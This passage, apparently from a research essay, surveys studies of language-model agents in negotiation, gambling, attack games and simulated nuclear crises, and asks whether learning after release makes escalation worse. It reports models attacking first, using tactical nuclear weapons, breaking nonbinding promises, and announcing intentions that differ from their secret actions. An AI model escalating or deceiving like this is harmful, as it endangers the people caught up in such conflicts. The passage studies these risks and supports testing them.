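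Whether such failures become catastrophic depends on how the agent generalises to stakes larger than any it has met. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares several ways it might respond. An agent that gives the stakes a fixed positive weight becomes more willing to take the action that serves its task as the stakes rise. An agent that averages over its experience is never more willing than its starting assumption or its most permissive experience would suggest, however high the stakes. That limit offers little protection if its past experience was very permissive. The paper suggests testing how an agent generalises by keeping its history fixed and raising only the stakes of the task.

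There is some evidence that AI agents can learn to bargain more aggressively. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fu and colleagues in which repeated play and self-criticism had this effect on language-model agents in a simple negotiation game. The game included no major disputes, so the study doesn't show whether the agents would also be more aggressive in those.

Other evidence suggests that it might not. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a sure sum and a gamble that was equally likely to pay 50% or 150% of its average value. It varied the sure sum to find the amount that each model considered as good as the gamble, and repeated this for average values from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how much of the gamble's average value each model would give up for certainty.

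| Model | Gamble worth $10 | Gamble worth $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | About 8% |

All four models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, would have accepted about $7.6 million instead of the largest gamble. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of neutral. In a separate set of realistic scenarios, some models refused to choose options with an explicit drastic consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Rewording the prompt hardly changed those choices.

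These results suggest that a model can be bold when the stakes are small and cautious when they are large, so a developer can't judge an agent's behaviour in a crisis from how it handles small sums. But the money was hypothetical, there was no opposing party, and the models weren't learning during the tests. Minor disputes could make a learning agent less cautious, just as harmless tasks led to fewer refusals in the experiments on agents with memory.

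### Language models in simulated conflicts

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), language models chose at the same time in each round whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking while the others did nothing. The next best result was peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was being attacked while doing nothing. Four models each played 20 games in each of four conditions, 320 in total. Games without an attack stopped after ten rounds, but the agents knew this in only one condition.

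| Condition | Games that ended in an attack | Peaceful rounds before an attack, on average | Attacks by a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% | 0.02 | 48% |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81% | 0.48 | 22% |
| Two agents, ten rounds announced | 100% | 1.70 | 35% |
| Two agents, public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 | 79% |

Announcing the number of rounds had the largest effect. In the tenth and last round, an agent has no future peace to lose, so attacking is the better choice. If both sides expect an attack in round ten, they have no reason to hold back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Some agents wrote out this argument before attacking.

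Messages reduced the number of wars but weren't binding. In one game, a GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without one round's notice. In another, an agent answered a peace proposal by announcing an immediate attack.

Across the four conditions, 96 percent of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 85 percent for Gemini, 75 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 32.5 percent for Claude Sonnet. Sonnet never attacked in the basic game or the one with messages, but all its games with an announced end finished in an attack.

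These figures don't show that the models would start a ruinous war, because the payoffs rewarded striking first and made mutual attack better than being attacked while doing nothing. In Chicken, by contrast, a clash is the worst result for both sides. The experiment also provides little evidence about learning, because 203 of the 231 attacks came in the first round, before the agents had any experience of each other.

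*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated longer crises with more destructive outcomes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models remembered recent turns best, along with any time a rival had gone far beyond its stated intention.

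No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7 percent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents escalated a less severe choice by GPT-5.2. The widely reported figure of 95 percent, from the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or displays, not the share in which they used the weapons.

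Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75 percent of those with one. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

These games also showed the danger of learning from low-stakes turns. In one, GPT-5.2 had often announced more aggressive moves than it made. On what turned out to be the final turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear strike. In another, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took an earlier empty threat by GPT-5.2 as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. The earlier turns were good evidence of how GPT-5.2 behaved when little was at stake, but not of how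 it would behave when it was about to lose.

Hammond and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. The agents in these three studies reacted to events within a crisis but did not learn from one game to the next.

### Could operators forbid learning in critical systems?

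An operator can turn off learning in any agent that controls something vital. Draft European aviation rules already exclude systems that learn in operation. Hammond and colleagues propose weaker restrictions for the most important systems, such as limits on the size and frequency of learning updates. Regulators could also require agents to pause, or to return to an earlier strategy, when their behaviour crosses a set threshold.

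A ban would stop the sequence at its second step if everyone kept to it. Rivals may not, because each would gain an advantage by letting its own agents adapt. The ban would also have to cover an AI adviser's notes on an enemy's past conduct as well as the adviser's weights. Agents outside the ban could still influence a system covered by it. For example, a frozen program that controls a power station might respond to prices set by trading agents that learn.

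### Could small losses teach caution?

Standing firm was always the better choice in the minor disputes above because an agent lost less in a clash than by yielding. If an agent lost 2 in a minor clash instead of 0.5, standing firm would be better only while the counterpart stood firm less than half the time. Frequent small losses would then teach agents to back down.

Agents that learn from small losses might still not learn enough caution. In this version, each agent does equally well by yielding or standing firm when the other stands firm half the time. If both also stand firm half the time in a major dispute, they clash one time in four, and each loses 250 on average. In the major dispute, the two choices are equally good when the other agent stands firm only one time in ten, and if both do so, the risk of a clash is 1 percent. Agents therefore learn enough caution from small losses only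 if they also adjust for the stakes. The models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested did adjust for the stakes when they gambled, but no one has tested whether a learner would do so against an opponent.

Developers could train agents on simulated major disputes, including after release, so that the agents wouldn't have to learn from a real crisis first. However, the simulations would cover only the kinds of crisis that their designers had thought of.

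### Could agents learn to cooperate?

Cooperation often benefits agents, so better learners may become better at finding ways to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that is closer to learning across games than the conflict simulations are. New generations of agents inherited the successful strategies of earlier ones in a game that rewarded cooperation. This selection preserved cooperation in one model but not in the others. Cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90 percent among Claude agents, began at around 70 percent and declined among GPT-4 agents, and was often below 60 percent among Gemini agents.

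The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published Clifton's agenda, agrees that very intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, but argues that intelligence may not be enough because agents can disagree about which agreement to accept. Suppose two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both would rather attend either concert together than go alone, yet if each insists on their own choice, they end up apart. The group found that a learning method designed to promote cooperation often failed in this game when the paired agents came from separate training runs, although it had succeeded in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where only one cooperative outcome stands out. Rival governments or companies would also train their agents separately.

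The group has proposed that owners agree in advance on what their agents should aim for and how they should learn, then punish anyone who departs from the agreement. It doesn't expect its own algorithm for this to be of much practical use. It also suggests surrogate goals, in which an agent comes to treat something harmless, such as a button being pressed, as if it mattered. A threatener would then threaten to press the button, which would hurt nobody. This works only if the threatener believes the agent will respond as it would to a real threat, which may be harder to establish if the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

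### Frozen agents can also escalate

Every agent in the conflict simulations was frozen, so agents can escalate without learning after release. This weakens the case for treating learning as the main danger. It also weakens the case for freezing agents as a remedy, since an operator could freeze one that already attacks whenever it faces a deadline.

Freezing a model makes a discovered fault easier to manage. A tester who found that deadlines made GPT-5.2 more aggressive could keep that version out of situations with deadlines. If the model kept learning, the trigger might change before a crisis, for better or worse.

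An experiment could measure how much learning adds to the danger. Researchers would take two copies of the same agent, freeze one, let the other learn from hundreds of minor disputes, and put both through the same simulated crises. If the learning agent escalated more often, they could repeat the test with somewhat larger losses in the minor disputes to see whether that prevents the increase.
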